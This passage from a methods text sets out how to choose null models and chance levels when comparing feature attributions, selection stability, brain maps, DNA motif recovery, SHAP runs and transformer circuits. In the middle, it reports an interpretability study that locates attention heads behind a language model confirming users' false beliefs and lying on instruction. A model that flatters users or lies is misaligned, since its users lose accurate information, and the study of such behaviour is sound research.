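Sechidis and colleagues compare every feature on one list with every feature on the other and add up the similarities. If duplicates have a similarity of 1 and unrelated features 0, the two lists in the duplicate example always score 5 out of 5. But the sum grows too quickly when lists contain whole groups. If both lists include all five members of a group, that group adds 25 to the sum instead of 5. In Hamer and Dupont's simulations, the measure built on this sum stayed roughly constant with the ordinary lasso. With the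 group lasso, it rose with group size in one scenario and eventually fell towards minus infinity in another.

Hamer and Dupont instead propose weighting each feature by its importance in the fitted model. A group of correlated features then has the same total weight whether it has one member or ten, and their measure stayed roughly constant with the group lasso. It fell with the ordinary lasso because it does not count the selection of different duplicates as agreement. Neither measure handled both kinds of selection.

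Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, cap the credit so that it can't exceed the largest overlap possible for lists of the given lengths. The version they recommend works as follows:

1. Count the features that are on both lists.
2. Among the features found only on list 1, count those that have a similar feature among those found only on list 2. Repeat this in the other direction and keep the smaller count. In their tests on real data, "similar" meant an absolute correlation of at least 0.9.
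3. Add the two numbers to get the adjusted overlap.
4. Draw random pairs of lists with the same lengths, compute the adjusted overlap for each pair, and average the results to get the chance level. They used 10,000 draws.
5. Apply the usual correction for chance. For lists of a and b features, the maximum is √(ab).

The chance level depends on which features resemble one another, so it has no general formula and step 4 must estimate it by simulation. In the duplicate example, the adjusted overlap is always 5, so the corrected score is 1, compared with 0.33 under the plain measure. Giving credit for similar features also raises the expected overlap of random lists, from 1.25 to 1.64. If an analyst gave this credit but kept the old chance level, random lists would score 0.10 on average instead of 0.

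Bommert and Rahnenführer compared seven measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, and then on feature sets from four real datasets. The only measure without a correction for chance differed most from the others on the real data. They recommend the fastest of four versions of their own measure, which match similar features in different ways, because all four gave almost identical results.

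The fast version can still overstate agreement. Suppose that list 1 has three features from group A and one from group B, and list 2 has one other feature from A and three others from B. Every feature on each list has a similar feature on the other, so the adjusted overlap is 4, although only two one-to-one matches are possible. If the threshold is so low that every feature counts as similar to every other, any two lists of equal length agree perfectly, the chance level is 1, and the corrected score is undefined.

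Attribution methods raise the more basic question of whether similar features deserve credit at all. In feature selection, either of two near-identical features gives a new model the same information. But an attribution method explains an existing model, which may use one duplicate and ignore the other. A method that selects the ignored duplicate has found the right signal in the data but is wrong about the model, and changing that feature alone won't change the prediction. A high adjusted score is evidence that two methods select the same information, while a high plain score is evidence that they select the same inputs. Both scores are worth reporting when they differ.

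### Shuffles that keep neighbours together

In images, long texts and DNA, neighbouring units are related but often don't fall into natural groups. A null model can allow for this by moving all of one method's scores together instead of shuffling them individually.

For example, suppose two methods each highlight a run of ten tokens in a text of 100. The analyst shifts one method's scores along the text by a random number of places, and scores that run off the end re-enter at the start. Of the 100 possible shifts, 11 give an overlap of five or more, a probability of 0.11. Shuffling the scores individually would give a probability of 0.0007. The mean overlap is 1 either way. But a text of 100 tokens has only 100 shifts, so the p-value can't fall below 0.01.

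Neuroscientists have studied such null models closely because they often compare maps of the brain's surface, such as maps of cortical thickness and receptor density. Nearby areas tend to have similar values, so two unrelated maps can easily correlate. According to *Spatial null models*, a website on these methods, naively shuffling values across locations destroys this spatial structure.

A popular alternative, the "spin test", projects one map onto a sphere, rotates the sphere by a random angle and projects the values back onto the brain. Neighbouring values stay close together but land on different anatomy. After many rotations, the analyst checks how often a rotated map correlates with the second map at least as strongly as the original did. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* describes another method, BrainSMASH, which shuffles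 the values and then smooths and rescales them until they are as spatially correlated as the original map.

Researchers can check these tests on simulated maps that have no real relationship. A test at the 5% level should find a significant correlation in 5% of pairs. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a July 2026 benchmark from the developers of a brain-mapping toolkit, used 500 pairs for each condition. At realistic levels of smoothness, naive shuffling gave false positives in 60% to 70% of pairs. The toolkit's default spatial null gave rates within or close to the 3.1% to 6.9% range expected from a correct test with that many pairs.

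The naive shuffle fails about as badly as theory predicts. NiSpace puts the effective degrees of freedom at roughly ten, whether the map has 70 regions or 400. With 200 regions, a naive test treats any correlation beyond about ±0.14 as significant. If the maps contain only about 12 independent values, the correlation between unrelated maps will exceed that threshold about two thirds of the time.

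In the same benchmark, spatial nulls gave too many false positives for maps with no spatial correlation and for extremely smooth ones. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, traced one source of error in the spin test. They generated 1,000 random maps at each of six levels of smoothness. The false-positive rate averaged 5% at every level for maps created on a sphere, but it rose with smoothness for maps created on the folded surface of the brain, because projecting that surface onto a sphere distorts distances. Discarding the 77.5% of rotations that distorted distances most brought the rate back to about 5%. Bazinet and colleagues warn that this cut-off may not suit other data, and that discarding rotations makes the test more likely to miss real relationships.

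Different spatial tests can also test different hypotheses. *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the spin test with one that pairs one person's map with another person's. The spin test checks whether a group's average maps match better than rotated ones, while the pairing test checks whether two maps from the same person match better than maps from different people. A significant result from either test doesn't show which feature of the maps produced it.

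Anyone who adapts these methods to attributions could check them in the same way by simulating unrelated score maps as smooth as the real ones and counting how often the test finds agreement. Shifts and rotations also assume that a highlighted region could have appeared anywhere. This is often false, because photographers tend to center their subjects and genomics researchers often crop DNA sequences around the site of interest.

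### Chance levels for DNA motifs

Han and Kim examined this problem in September 2026, using models that predict where transcription factors bind. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA, usually at a short pattern of letters called a motif. We might expect a good attribution method to highlight the motif, so the comparison here is between a method and a reference rather than between two methods.

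They use a score from Zhou and colleagues. If the annotated motif has L letters, the score finds the stretch of L letters with the highest total attribution and measures what fraction of the motif it covers. In a sequence of N letters, the expected coverage for a randomly placed stretch is

L/(N − L + 1).

The stretch has N − L + 1 possible starting points. If it starts where the motif starts, it covers all L letters, and each step left or right reduces the overlap by one letter. Adding up the overlaps over all starting points gives L², provided the motif isn't near either end of the sequence. Dividing by the number of starting points and by L gives the formula.

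For CTCF, a factor with a 19-letter motif, the chance level in a window of 512 letters is 19/494 = 0.038. Picking 19 separate letters at random would give nearly the same average, 0.037, but would miss the motif completely about half the time, while a random stretch of 19 letters misses it 93% of the time. Han and Kim found a similarly uneven spread in the real scores, which were mostly near 0 or near 1 for each sequence.

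Across 268 factors, motif lengths ran from 6 to 21 letters, so the chance level ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427, a 3.6-fold difference. The difference matters most when recovery is low. A score of 0.05 is about four times chance for the shortest motifs but barely above chance for the longest. The correction makes little difference to a score of 0.50 at either length.

The formula treats every position as equally likely, but the motifs cluster near the centre because the windows are centred on binding sites. A method that favoured the centre would therefore find more motifs without using the sequence. To allow for this, Han and Kim simulated a positional null from the observed distribution of motif positions. This raised the chance level for CTCF from 0.038 to 0.070. Across the five transcription factors they studied in detail, the new chance level was 1.6 to 2.0 times the original.

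They also argue that stricter null models leave the expected score much the same and change only the spread of scores. This is true of clustering, as in the example with blocks, but their own positional levels show that favoured positions also change the expected score.

Even the positional null may be too lenient. Suppose 20% of motifs start at the same position and the rest are widely scattered. A position drawn at random from this distribution would match a motif's start about 4% of the time, but a method that always chose the most common position would match it 20% of the time. Always choosing the most common position would therefore be a stricter baseline.

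### The five factors after correction

Zhou and colleagues chose five factors to test different abilities. CTCF and MAX were positive controls, which any valid method should pass. GATA1 tested spatial precision, because they expected its motif to be short, around six letters. SP1 and TBP tested whether methods could find a motif against a misleading background, rich in the letters G and C for SP1 and in A and T for TBP.

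Han and Kim didn't have the original attributions, so they retrained two of the three models that Zhou and colleagues had used and applied one attribution method, Integrated Gradients. The table shows their results. The corrected scores use the lower of the two positional levels, and the last column averages five training runs for CTCF and GATA1 and three for the others.

| Factor | Motif length | Uniform chance level | Positional chance levels | Raw recovery | Corrected score | Mean corrected score over repeated runs |
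|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.038 | 0.070 or 0.089 | 0.586 | +0.555 | +0.568 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.022 | 0.044 or 0.046 | 0.502 | +0.479 | +0.409 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.020 | 0.036 or 0.049 | 0.339 | +0.314 | +0.293 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.030 | 0.053 or 0.066 | 0.013 | −0.042 | −0.011 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.030 | 0.048 or 0.069 | 0.009 | −0.041 | −0.009 |

The paper has two sets of positional levels and doesn't explain the difference, but switching to the higher set changes each corrected score by less than 0.03. The paper also attributes the recovery figures to the retrained models in one place and to a published plot in another, though the main text supports the first attribution.

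Han and Kim read the original study as sorting the factors into three classes: good recovery for CTCF and MAX, degraded recovery for GATA1, and almost none for SP1 and TBP. They conclude that this classification "does not survive correction", because GATA1 has the second-highest corrected score, ahead of one of the positive controls. They find only two classes, with three factors above chance and two at or below it.

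The two classes are well supported, but the correction did not move GATA1, which was already second on raw recovery in the retrained models, at 0.502 against 0.339 for MAX. The published results didn't quite follow the three classes either. Zhou and colleagues reported median recovery of 0.2 to 0.4 for both GATA1 and MAX, and above 0.5 for CTCF. The three classes match the roles Zhou and colleagues assigned to the factors in advance better than they match the scores.

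As a consistency check, Han and Kim also read approximate scores from the published plot and divided them by the uniform chance levels. The ratios were similar, at 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1, but ratios favour factors with low chance levels. These ratios correspond to raw recoveries of about 0.59, 0.31 and 0.29, and corrected scores of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.28. On the published figures, GATA1 is therefore close to MAX and well below CTCF, with or without the correction.

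The order of GATA1 and MAX is uncertain in the retrained models too. Over five runs, the corrected score for GATA1 ranged from 0.271 to 0.491, which contains the entire range for MAX (0.276 to 0.326). The models' accuracy hardly changed between runs, so checking accuracy would not have revealed this variation. The gap between these two factors and TBP or SP1 is much larger than the variation between runs.

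The correction is most useful for TBP and SP1. Their raw scores are low but positive, and comparing them with chance shows no evidence that the method found the motif. The corrected scores are negative but so close to zero that the sign means little, as Han and Kim point out. The positional null assumes that an uninformative method would favour the centre, as the motifs do, but for SP1 the highest attribution was at position 5, while the motif was at 244.

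### Whether the model needed the motif

A method can fail to highlight a motif because it misrepresents the model, or because the model never used the motif. Han and Kim try to separate these explanations with a composition screen. They scramble each bound sequence to break up its motifs while preserving the count of every pair of adjacent letters. If the model scores the scrambled sequences at least as high as the originals, it can do the task without the order of the letters, and a faithful attribution method has no motif to highlight.

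They also compared each model with a simple classifier that only counts short strings of letters. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bound sequence above a randomly chosen unbound one. The full model's AUC was higher by 0.319 for CTCF, 0.240 for GATA1 and 0.202 for MAX, but only by about 0.095 for TBP and SP1. For these last two factors, completely random sequences also scored higher than real bound ones, at 0.983 against 0.745 for TBP and 0.946 against 0.917 for SP1. Low motif recovery for TBP and SP1 is therefore weak evidence against the attribution method.

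The screen is inconclusive for some factors. For MAX, random sequences scored 0.861, almost as high as the 0.873 for real ones, yet the attributions still recovered its motif well above chance. A model may use a motif when it is present and still give a high score when it is absent. The screen also undermines the original contrast between SP1 and TBP, because their bound sequences had almost the same share of G and C (0.580 and 0.582).

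Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing attributions with random baselines and shuffled sequences, but they report their motif scores without either. Favoured positions also matter for their comparisons between methods. If both methods selected only from the central 100 of the 512 positions, whatever the model had learned, the chance Jaccard index for two top-20 lists would be 0.113 instead of 0.020. An index of 0.10 would then be slightly below chance instead of five times the chance level.

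## Choosing a null model and running a permutation test

Allowing for favoured positions nearly doubled the chance level for some DNA motifs, so the choice of null model can matter as much as the agreement itself. A permutation test compares the observed agreement with the chosen null model, even where no formula exists. The analyst shuffles one method's results many times, measures agreement after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as high as in the real data. Deciding what to shuffle is the hard part because, as *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) points out, the shuffling scheme determines which hypothesis the test addresses.

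### The procedure in order

1. State the claim that the agreement is meant to support. "These methods do better than guessing" is much weaker than "these methods find the words that the model used in this sentence", and the two claims need different null models.
2. Fix the pool and the statistic. The pool should contain only units that the methods could have selected, so padding comes out first. The statistic might be feature agreement averaged over all inputs.
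3. Decide what the shuffle must preserve. This should include anything that could produce agreement without supporting the claim, such as list length or a shared preference for certain positions.
4. Draw B shuffles and recompute the statistic after each one. If the analyst chose the best k, layer or pair of methods after seeing the results, every shuffle has to repeat that choice.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles with agreement at least as high as observed)/(B + 1).
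6. Report the excess over the chance level, with a confidence interval, next to p.

The pseudocode below uses a mismatched-input null, which compares one method's result on one input with the other method's result on a different input. Using another null model changes only the shuffling step and the chance level.

```
# first[i], second[i]: top-k sets from the two methods for input i
observed = mean over i of agreement(first[i], second[i])

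count = 0
repeat B times:
    order = random reordering of inputs, within groups of equal length
    shuffled = mean over i of agreement(first[i], second[order[i]])
    if shuffled >= observed: count = count + 1

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)
chance = mean agreement over pairs of different inputs of equal length
excess = observed - chance
```

A random reordering leaves, on average, one input per group in its original place. The p-value is still valid, but these matches would bias the chance level towards the observed value in small samples, so the code computes the chance level only from pairs of different inputs. For the confidence interval, the analyst can resample the inputs with replacement, recompute the excess each time and take the middle 95% of the results. Resampling can duplicate an input, so the chance level should also exclude pairs of copies of the same input.

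The 1 in the formula for p counts the original arrangement, which is one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that a full list of arrangements could never give a p-value of zero, so a random sample of them shouldn't either. Leaving out the 1 makes p too small by about 1/B. The error is worst when the analyst corrects for many tests, because a p-value of zero stays zero after any correction. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the sampled arrangements all differ from one another and from the original.

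With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or 0.001 for 999 shuffles. With 99 shuffles, p can reach 0.01, but the estimate is still imprecise. If none of the 99 shuffles matches the observed agreement, the 95% interval for the true probability of a match runs from 0 to 0.037.

### Null models from loosest to strictest

| Null model | What it preserves | What rejecting it establishes |
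|---|---|---|
| Uniform size-matched | Pool size and list lengths | The lists overlap more than blind draws would |
| Matched by layer or type | Also the number of units each list takes from each layer or type | The methods agree within layers, beyond a shared preference for certain layers |
| Score-weighted | List lengths and how prominent each unit generally is | The methods agree on more than the units that usually score highly |
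| Mismatched-input | Each method's complete lists, including favoured units and clusters | The agreement depends on the particular input |

The uniform null is the hypergeometric calculation from earlier. It is a weak baseline, but results don't always beat it. In *Worse than Random*, Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues (2027) compared unsupervised feature selection algorithms with the average of 100 random selections. Across 23 datasets, none led to significantly better classification or clustering than random selection.

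Matching by layer matters for attention heads, because two rankings may both favour the same few layers. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked heads once by how strongly they distinguish true from false statements, and again by their response when a user states a wrong belief and asks the model to confirm it. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13, compared with 1.08 expected under the uniform null. When Pandey shuffled the head labels within each layer 10,000 times, the overlap remained significant (p < 0.0001) in all eight models tested this way.

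The layer-matched null can raise the chance level considerably. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer. If both lists took three heads from each of the same five layers, they would share 5 × 3 × 3/8 ≈ 5.6 heads on average. Pandey reports p-values under the layer-matched null but compares the overlap only with the uniform chance level, so it is unclear how far the overlap exceeds the layer-matched chance level.

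A score-weighted null draws prominent units more often. The weights should come from outside the comparison, for example from how often each position is on a method's list for other inputs. If two methods choose unit i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, independently of each other, their expected overlap is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all units. When both have the same preferences, the chance level of feature agreement is

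(k/n)(1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the selection probabilities divided by their mean. With equal probabilities, CV is zero and the formula returns k/n.

Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, found a similar pattern in data on genes, traded products and recipes. In sparse networks, the leading correction to the hypergeometric mean depends on how unequally popular the items are. The hypergeometric variance ignores popularity but was still accurate in all three datasets. Unequal popularity therefore mainly shifts the chance level, as favoured positions did for DNA motifs.

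Catalano and Mantegna used an algorithm called Curveball as their benchmark. For attributions, it would take a table with one row per input and one column per position, and exchange selections between rows while keeping every row and column total fixed. Each input would keep its k selections, and each position would be selected as often as before. They stress that keeping these totals fixed makes Curveball a useful benchmark, not the ground truth.

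Pandey also used a matched control of this kind when testing what the shared heads do. Switching off the 24 shared heads in Mistral-7B shifted its preference between two answers by 0.45. Switching off random sets of heads shifted it by 0.01, but switching off heads with the same output strength as the shared ones shifted it by 0.31. Most of the apparent effect in that model could therefore come from choosing strong heads. In five other models, the effect of the shared heads differed much more clearly from that of the matched ones.

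The mismatched-input null preserves the most, because it uses real lists from both methods and breaks only the link between them. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used it to test whether neural networks represent the world more similarly as they grow. They kept one network's representations fixed and shuffled the other's across inputs. Some similarity scores stayed well above zero after the shuffle, and these scores were higher for wider networks. After they corrected for this, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared, but networks still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours.

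For circuits, the control can be an unrelated task instead of a mismatched input. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve correctness, and the overlap fell from 13 heads to five. Under the uniform null, two lists of 15 would share five or more heads with probability 0.002, so even this control comparison looks significant. The original overlap of 13 is clearly above the control. But when Pandey compared the same model's heads for agreeing with users and for lying on instruction, the lists shared six, which is 5.5 times the uniform chance level but hardly more than the control. Evidence that these two tasks share a mechanism in this model therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as Pandey's tracing of the connections between heads.

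*Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve, 2014) argues that null models that preserve more of the data usually give larger p-values. For example, *The Genomic HyperBrowser* (2011) found significant overlap between two kinds of DNA segment in fewer regions of the genome when the shuffle preserved the lengths of the segments and the gaps between them.

The rule has exceptions. Suppose someone tests whether the first 100 tosses of a coin contain too many heads, and shuffles the tosses in pairs to preserve any link between neighbours. The number of heads will vary more between shuffles than if single tosses were shuffled, raising p, if heads tend to follow heads, but it will vary less, lowering p, if heads tend to follow tails. The four null models in the table also aren't strictly nested. A score-weighted null might ignore layers, and block shuffles preserve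 neighbours but not favoured positions.

### A shared habit that looks like agreement

Suppose two methods each select five tokens from sentences of 40 tokens. Both always select the first and last tokens, regardless of the model's behavior, and pick the other three at random from the remaining 38. They therefore always share two tokens and share another 3 × 3/38 ≈ 0.237 on average by chance, so their expected feature agreement is 2.237/5 ≈ 0.447.

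The uniform chance level is 5/40 = 0.125. Over 200 sentences, the average agreement of random lists has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so 0.447 is more than 30 standard deviations above chance. A permutation test with 999 shuffles would give the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, even though nothing in the lists that produced 0.447 depends on the sentence.

The mismatched-input null pairs the first method's list for one sentence with the second method's list for another. Both lists still contain the first and last token, and the other three tokens match only by chance, so the chance level is also 0.447. The excess is zero on average, and the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score-weighted formula gives the same chance level, since CV² is 2.58 and 0.125 × (1 + 2.58) = 0.447.

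Now suppose the model also relies on one other token in each sentence, at a random position, and both methods always find it. Each method picks its remaining two tokens at random.

| What the methods share | Observed agreement | Corrected score, uniform null | Corrected score, mismatched-input null |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last token | 0.447 | 0.37 | 0 |
| First and last token, plus the token the model used | 0.622 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

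The mismatched-input null detects the real agreement and removes the habit. The uniform null gives a positive score in both rows.

Pairing sentences of different lengths can lower the chance level. The last token is at position 40 in a 40-token sentence but at position 30 in a 30-token sentence. If the shuffle paired these two sentences, the lists would still share the first token but usually not the last, and the chance level would drop to 0.263. An analyst can avoid this by pairing only sentences of equal length or by counting some positions from the end. If the first and last tokens are markers that the software adds to every text, it may be simpler to drop them from the pool.

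### When a null model removes real agreement

A stricter null isn't always better. Suppose a COMPAS model relies on the same three features for every defendant, and two methods correctly report those three each time. Their agreement is 1.00, and the uniform chance level is 3/7 = 0.43. But because every defendant has the same list, the mismatched-input chance level is also 1.00, so the excess is zero even though both methods are right.

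The mismatched-input null suits claims about individual inputs, but it can't test whether two methods agree on what the model relies on in general. It also can't distinguish a tendency of the methods from a constant feature of the model, since both remain after the inputs are shuffled. Telling them apart requires changing the model, for example by giving it random weights.

Prompts written from a template cause the same problem. If the decisive name is always the fourth word, two methods that find it will agree even across different prompts. The analyst can mix prompts in which the name appears at different positions, or compare results from different tasks. A score-weighted null can have a similar problem if its weights come from the scores being compared. Units that both methods rate highly for good reasons then get high weights, so the null reproduces part of the agreement it is supposed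 to test.

Ferkingstad and colleagues note that a null model that preserves every feature of the data can only reproduce the data, so no test is possible. When it is unclear which null model fits the claim, reporting the excess agreement over both the uniform null and the mismatched-input null shows readers how much of the agreement is common to all inputs.

### Repeated SHAP runs and two artificial references

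Some studies compare their results with an artificial random process instead of shuffled data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for repeated runs of a single method. SHAP fills in "absent" features with values from a background sample of the data, so a new sample can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

Their dual-seed design separates two sources of variation. One random seed controls how the model is trained, and the other controls the choice of 100 background examples. They made five runs with different training seeds and a fixed explainer setting, then five runs with different background seeds and a fixed model. On two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more. On two datasets of about 45,000 people each, rerunning SHAP did. (The second seed didn't control all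 the randomness inside SHAP, so the background sample may not account for all of that variation.)

To judge whether two runs differed by a lot, they built one reference for distances between raw scores and another for rankings. The first uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for dividing a total into random shares. It divides a total of T among d features, where a leading group of r features receives a share ρ on average. The typical distance (root mean square) between two such random divisions is

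√[ (2T²/(κ + 1)) · (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)) ],

where a larger κ means less variation. With T = 0.4, ten features, r = 3, ρ = 0.7 and κ = 10, the distance is 0.155. They varied ρ and κ and used the lowest result as a threshold, which is 0.125 for ten features.

The reference for rankings is a Mallows model, which gives each ranking a probability proportional to qᵐ, where m is the number of feature pairs it orders differently from a central ranking. At q = 0 the model always returns the central ranking, and as q approaches 1 all rankings become equally likely. Hwang and colleagues drew two rankings from models with the same central ranking, with q set to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and again used the lowest average distance as the threshold.

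The share of run pairs that exceeded the threshold for raw scores rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The top-three features looked much less stable. With random background samples, the share of comparisons above the Jaccard threshold reached 24% on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on the credit-scoring dataset Give Me Some Credit. The paper concludes that distances between scores can hide changes in the features that people read.

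The Mallows reference models partial agreement rather than independence, because both rankings are noisy versions of the same ranking. With ten features and q = 0.3, the average Jaccard distance between top-three sets is 0.30, compared with 0.80 for two independent rankings. Sets that differ by a single feature have a distance of 0.5, so a pair is above the threshold whenever its top-three sets are not identical. Two rankings drawn from the reference would be above the threshold 57% of the time. The runs behind the 49% figure therefore agreed slightly better than pairs drawn from the reference.

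The contrast between the two measures also depends on how lenient each reference is. In the Dirichlet example, the standard deviation of a leading feature's share is more than half its average. Two explanations could differ substantially and still fall below that threshold, so a rate of 0% is weak evidence of stability. Hwang and colleagues chose the parameters of both references to roughly match the variation they had observed, so comparing that variation with the references is a poor way to judge whether it is large. They describe the references as pragmatic yardsticks and say the ranges are not tests with a fixed error rate.

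Some of their findings can be interpreted without a chance baseline. For one neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. A person refused a loan could therefore get a different main reason after a rerun, even with the same model and decision.

### Shuffling the labels before training

A permutation test can also shuffle the labels before training. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell tumours from normal tissue, varying how strongly training penalised large coefficients, and studied which genes the models' explanations highlighted. In a separate control, Bensmail retrained the models on shuffled labels, using 20 splits of the data and 20 penalty strengths, so that there was no real relationship to learn.

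Two explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.754 with the real labels, 0.511 and 0.536 in the two null conditions, and about zero in a fully randomised control. After correction for the null conditions, agreement is 0.50 and 0.47, or about half of the way from the null similarity to perfect agreement, whereas comparing 0.754 with zero would suggest strong agreement.

The models trained on shuffled labels had an accuracy of 90.6%, below the 93.1% from always predicting the more common class. Their explanations were similar to one another but almost unrelated to those from the real labels, with a cosine of at most 0.079. A fixed preference for certain genes therefore can't explain why the shuffled-label explanations agreed with one another. The models may have picked up the same accidental patterns from overlapping sets of patients. The clustering procedure also found an average of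 two groups of explanations in the shuffled data, so finding several groups in the real data is not evidence of distinct explanations.

Bensmail also rebuilt a published study of radiation resistance and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. Pairs of refits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.099 for their top 50 genes and 0.577 for their top 500. Bensmail suggests that the longer lists overlap more because of their length, but length alone can't explain the increase, since the uniform chance level for 500 out of 22,835 genes is only 0.011.

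Tied scores are a more likely explanation. An index of 0.577 means that two lists share about 366 of their 500 genes, so a typical gene on one list would be on about 15 of the 20 lists. Yet the 500 genes with the highest average attribution were on only 3.5 lists on average, so most of the shared genes must have had very low attributions. If each model used far fewer than 500 genes, genes with a score of zero would fill the rest of each list, and sorting software could pick the same ones every time. Removing unused genes from the pool would test this.

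### Large samples, shared runs and many tests

With many inputs, even a trivial excess can be statistically significant, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 COMPAS defendants. It helps to decide in advance how large an excess would matter, then check whether the confidence interval lies above it.

Two lists can overlap far more than chance predicts and still be mostly different. The refits in Bensmail's reconstruction shared about nine of their top 50 genes, while random lists would share 0.11 on average. That is strong evidence against random selection, but two researchers using different refits would still disagree on about 41 of their 50 genes.

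Pairs that share a method or a run aren't independent. Five SHAP runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four, so one unusual run affects 40% of the comparisons. Bensmail's 400 explanations give 79,800 pairs. Treating these as independent would give a standard error of about 0.0002 for the average similarity, even though the data came from only 20 divisions of the same patients. Bensmail therefore gives no p-value for the difference between real and shuffled labels.

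The remedy is to resample or shuffle the runs or methods and then rebuild the pairs. For a table of pairwise similarities, this means reordering its rows and columns together, as *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* does. Shuffling individual cells would treat every pair as a separate observation.

Shuffling pairs of methods instead of the methods themselves can make the smallest possible p-value much too low when there are few methods. For example, the four gradient-based methods in the study by Krishna and colleagues fell into two groups of two. Four methods form six pairs, so shuffling the pairs gives 15 ways to choose which two count as "within a group", and a minimum p-value of 1/15. But four methods can form two groups of two in only three ways, so the correct minimum is 1/3. Thousands of inputs can show that these particular methods agree on this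 model, but a general claim about families of methods would need more methods from each family.

Testing many pairs raises the chance of a false positive. Six methods form 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 54% of the time. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.0033. Catalano and Mantegna point out that there must be enough shuffles for a p-value to reach the corrected level. For 15 tests, that means at least 299. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with the significance level divided by 15, the next smallest with the level divided by 14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails.

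If a study reports only the best result, the test can compare it with the best result from each shuffle. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a language model's internal activity. The largest difference between two sets of texts was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the text labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p is 1/201. This comparison accounts for the search over all the features without a separate correction.

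Searching for the best-matching layers has the same effect on comparisons between networks, because deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the search after every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does the same with 500 shuffles per pair of models. It applies the same shuffle to every layer, which preserves the relationships between layers within each model.

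Procedures with several stages also need to be rerun in full for each shuffle. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects attention heads this way, repeating the attribution, the shortlist of 192 heads, the screening of 48 and the final selection every time. Shuffling only after the selection would ignore the advantage the heads gained from being chosen. The paper also treats a comparison as untestable if it has fewer than eight independent pairs of examples, and warns that rejecting the null doesn't prove that the selected heads are the only mechanism.

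Choosing the null model after seeing the results is another form of undisclosed multiple testing. An analyst who tries four null models and reports the one with the smallest p-value will usually report the loosest null model, which supports the weakest claim. The safest protection is to write down the claim, the null model and the statistic before computing any agreement. If the analyst adds a null model later, the paper should still report the results under the original one.

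## Comparing circuits of different sizes

The pool for an attribution method is usually obvious, since it is the input's columns, words or pixels, but circuits have no such natural pool. A researcher can describe the same part of GPT-2 small as a set of attention heads or as a set of edges, and the chance level for typical circuits can differ more than 30-fold between the two. Circuits also range from ten edges to half the network, and their sizes affect both the overlap expected by chance and the largest possible overlap.

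### One network, several pools

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 32,491 edges in the graph that most circuit studies use. The table gives chance levels for two circuits of equal size under the size-matched null.

| Units | Pool | Size of each circuit | Chance feature agreement | Expected Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 26 | 0.18 | 0.101 |
| Edges | 32,491 | 200 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
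| Edges | 32,491 | 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Edges | 32,491 | 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.066 |
| Edges | 32,491 | 16,000 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

These are realistic sizes. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect-object task (the "Mary and John" sentences) has 26 heads. For the same task, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used EAP-IG, a method that estimates the importance of edges from gradients. The resulting circuits needed 1,000 edges to reproduce 85% of the model's behaviour, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. Moving the target from 85% to 95% therefore raises the chance level about 20-fold.

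A Jaccard index of 0.10 is no better than chance for two circuits of 26 heads, six times the chance level for two circuits of 1,000 edges, and less than a third of the chance level for two circuits of 16,000 edges.

The number of edges depends on the counting convention. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, of which 870 lead into attention layers and 1,171 lead elsewhere. The larger graph, with 32,491 edges, gives each of a layer's 12 heads separate query, key and value inputs, so each of the 870 edges becomes 36 (870 × 36 + 1,171 = 32,491). For two random circuits of 200 edges, the expected Jaccard index is 0.052 in the smaller graph and 0.003 in the larger one.

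*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists further options, including whole layers, single neurons and separate token positions.

### Units that could never be selected

The pool should contain only units that a method could have selected. This rule is easy to apply when a method considers only attention heads, because all other components are left out.

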